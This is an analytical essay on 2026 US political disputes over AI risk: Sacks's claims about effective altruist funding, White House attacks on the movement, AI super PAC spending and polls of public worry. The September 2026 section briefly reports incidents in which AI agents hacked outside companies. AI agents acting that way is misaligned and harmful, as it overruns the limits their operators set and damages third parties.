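### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

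In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser, argued that Americans' distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires with $1 billion to spend. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explains that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

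Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, but her total of more than $1 billion covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, so it does not measure spending on publicity. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, an effective altruist blogger, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. Both sides may be partly right, since organisations can share a donor without taking instructions from it.

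Sacks claimed that "propaganda money" had worked, citing as evidence that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index gives the same figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. An American publicity campaign is unlikely to explain the low Dutch figure. China also differs from these countries in wealth, trust in government and what the news media are allowed to print.

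The donors do try to influence news coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes how the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters at organisations such as Bloomberg, NBC News and the *Guardian*. The money comes from Open Philanthropy and other funders close to the movement. The funding probably leads to more stories about AI's dangers. To show that it changed public opinion, Sacks would need evidence that people who read those stories became more worried than similar people who did not.

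### September 2026

By 13 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all called for slower AI development, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. That day, Trump accused "negative forces" of predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

On Monday, Trump went further, describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and himself as a sufficient guardrail (Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026)). He added that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). The same day, he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the robots will not be taking over".

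The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In February, during a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already accused the company of using effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

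About a week later, a memo attacking the movement was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The memo accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It also names Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network.

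The memo's description is hostile but recognisable. Effective altruists do count a foreigner's wellbeing as much as a fellow citizen's, some worry about the welfare of shrimp, and strong longtermists give most weight to people who do not yet exist. But these beliefs have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. The memo tries to discredit effective altruists' warnings about AI only by associating them with beliefs that most Americans find strange, and the same reasoning would discredit their support for malaria nets.

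Association with effective altruism is also a poor guide to who was giving the warnings. Neither Altman nor Musk is an effective altruist, and Amodei denies being one. Anthropic's Amanda Askell told *Wired* that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization", though the company had an interest in distancing itself from the movement because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Some of the administration's reasons for attacking effective altruism had little to do with philosophy. Forlini lists fears that the United States would lose ground to China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market, and describes the attacks as a way to discredit concerns about AI before they led to legislation. Curi and Caputo's sources thought Amodei's politics made him an easy target, and one senior official said he was "a little too weird" for Trump.

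Critics on the left also attack effective altruism, as an ideology for billionaires. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the *New Republic*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. The White House, by contrast, attacks it as a threat to billionaires' companies.

### Trump's changing position

Trump soon stopped treating the whole subject as a hoax. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements"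 needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

He had therefore changed how he described the danger much more than he had changed his policy. Voters may have influenced this change, since 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. But further incidents or advice from his officials could also explain it.

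### Was there a coordinated campaign?

The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, has made the most detailed case that effective altruists coordinated the push for an AI slowdown. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a compulsory slowdown by exploiting events such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that attack on 21 July. Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced AI bills on 23 July, and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July.

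Some of this is true, since people with shared beliefs and donors evidently helped to organise the letter. Its organisers acknowledged help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which is close to the movement.

Other links are much weaker. Wang mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022 and Hedley did not join Longview until 2024. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so he is an unlikely opponent of it. He had also worked on safety at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation for his interest in AI safety.

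Wang also points to Adler's donation to Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a political network called Public First that supports stronger AI rules. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the donation at $10,000, about 0.05% of the $20.74 million the committee had raised by the end of September. About $19.5 million of that total came from other parts of Public First.

The article calls the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, "primarily funded by Anthropic". But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had contributed $20 million by the end of June, a quarter of the total. By contrast, Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the law does not require this kind of nonprofit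 to name its donors.

Even if every link were sound, the links would show that the organisers knew one another, but not that they planned a crisis. A message or plan from before 21 July would be evidence of premeditation. The attack was real, and OpenAI helped to disclose it, even though its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict AI rules. One of the two bills was an amended version of an earlier one, so the attack did not give its sponsor the idea. Campaigners for any cause move quickly when an event supports them, as opponents of nuclear power did after the Chernobyl accident, which they had not caused.

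### The super PACs

The companies and investors who oppose strict rules have a coordinated network of their own. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws.

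Public First was created to oppose Leading the Future. Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for Congress in June, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

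Brad Carson, who leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, argued at the "Worthy Successor" symposium that AI should remain a tool. That position fits poorly with the memo's claim that the movement cares more about "possible machine minds" than about Americans.

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. A week before the November election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Committees linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

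A high rate of victories can hide such failures, because a committee that backs enough certain winners can claim a success rate above 90% without changing any results. Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, which told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

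### Open advocacy and concealment

People on each side of the dispute accuse the other side of hiding something. An attempt to influence policy is concealed if the public cannot find out who is paying or what they are paying for. Open letters, published grants and television advertisements that name their sponsors are also attempts to influence policy, but anyone can see who is behind them.

| Activity | What the public can find out | What it cannot |
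|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Which companies the signatories work for, and which nonprofits helped | What the organisers discussed in private |
| Horizon fellowships | The main grants and many of the host offices | What the fellows advise, and who gave through a donor-advised fund |
| Public First | Who gives to its super PACs | Who gives to its nonprofit |
| Leading the Future | Who gives to its super PACs | Who gives to its nonprofit, Build American AI |

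Public First and Leading the Future conceal donors in the same legal way. Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit and stipulated that none of it could go to elections, but the gift can still free up other money for them. If a group has budgeted $20 million of its own money for research and $20 million for elections, and Anthropic pays for the research, the group can spend all $40 million on elections without breaking the condition.

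Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The Intercept*, which found that the Leading the Future network had moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to *The Intercept*.

David Sacks also backs a political nonprofit, Innovation Council Action. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the group planned to score members of Congress by their support for Trump's AI policies and use the scores to decide whom to help. Sacks is entitled to back it, but doing so weakens his complaint that the other side is using money to influence policy.

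### What the public believes

Polls from autumn 2026 only partly support the claim that donors manufactured Americans' fear of AI. If they had, people should mainly fear what the donors fear. *Politico*'s poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were "much more worried" about other people using AI to do harm.

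*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on the Associated Press poll, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, Trump's main argument for speed. The worry crosses party lines, so an attack on effective altruism, a mostly left-wing movement, also targets a concern that many Republicans share.

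CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. Data centres also anger people, for reasons that have little to do with effective altruism. On election day, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

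Forlini suggests, citing the *Politico* poll, that hostility to AI has grown since the administration began its attacks, but the timing makes this doubtful. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a matching result by 16 September, two days after Trump's "hoax" post. The pollsters probably asked many of their questions before most people had heard of the campaign against effective altruism. To measure the campaign's effect, they would have to ask similar samples the same questions before and after it.

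The high polling figures for extinction are compatible with a message test on 1,063 people in which extinction performed worst. A poll measures whether people accept a claim put to them, while a message test compares how well different arguments work. Suppose 63 out of 100 voters see a moderate risk of extinction, but only 10 of them call it their main worry about AI, while 40 of the 100 name jobs. A speech about extinction would tell most of the 63 something they already believed and leave many of the others unconvinced, whereas a speech about jobs would address the main worry of many more people.

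"Moderate risk" is also vague, and someone may choose that answer without having thought about the question before. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that a few headlines can slightly raise belief in the danger, but such a small rise may not change how anyone votes.

The public's fears therefore probably have several causes. Effective altruists and rationalists warned about extinction for years, which may help explain why so many people now recognise the idea. The incidents of 2026 gave people further reason to take it seriously. Neither the warnings nor the incidents explain why truck drivers fear for their jobs or why towns reject data centres.
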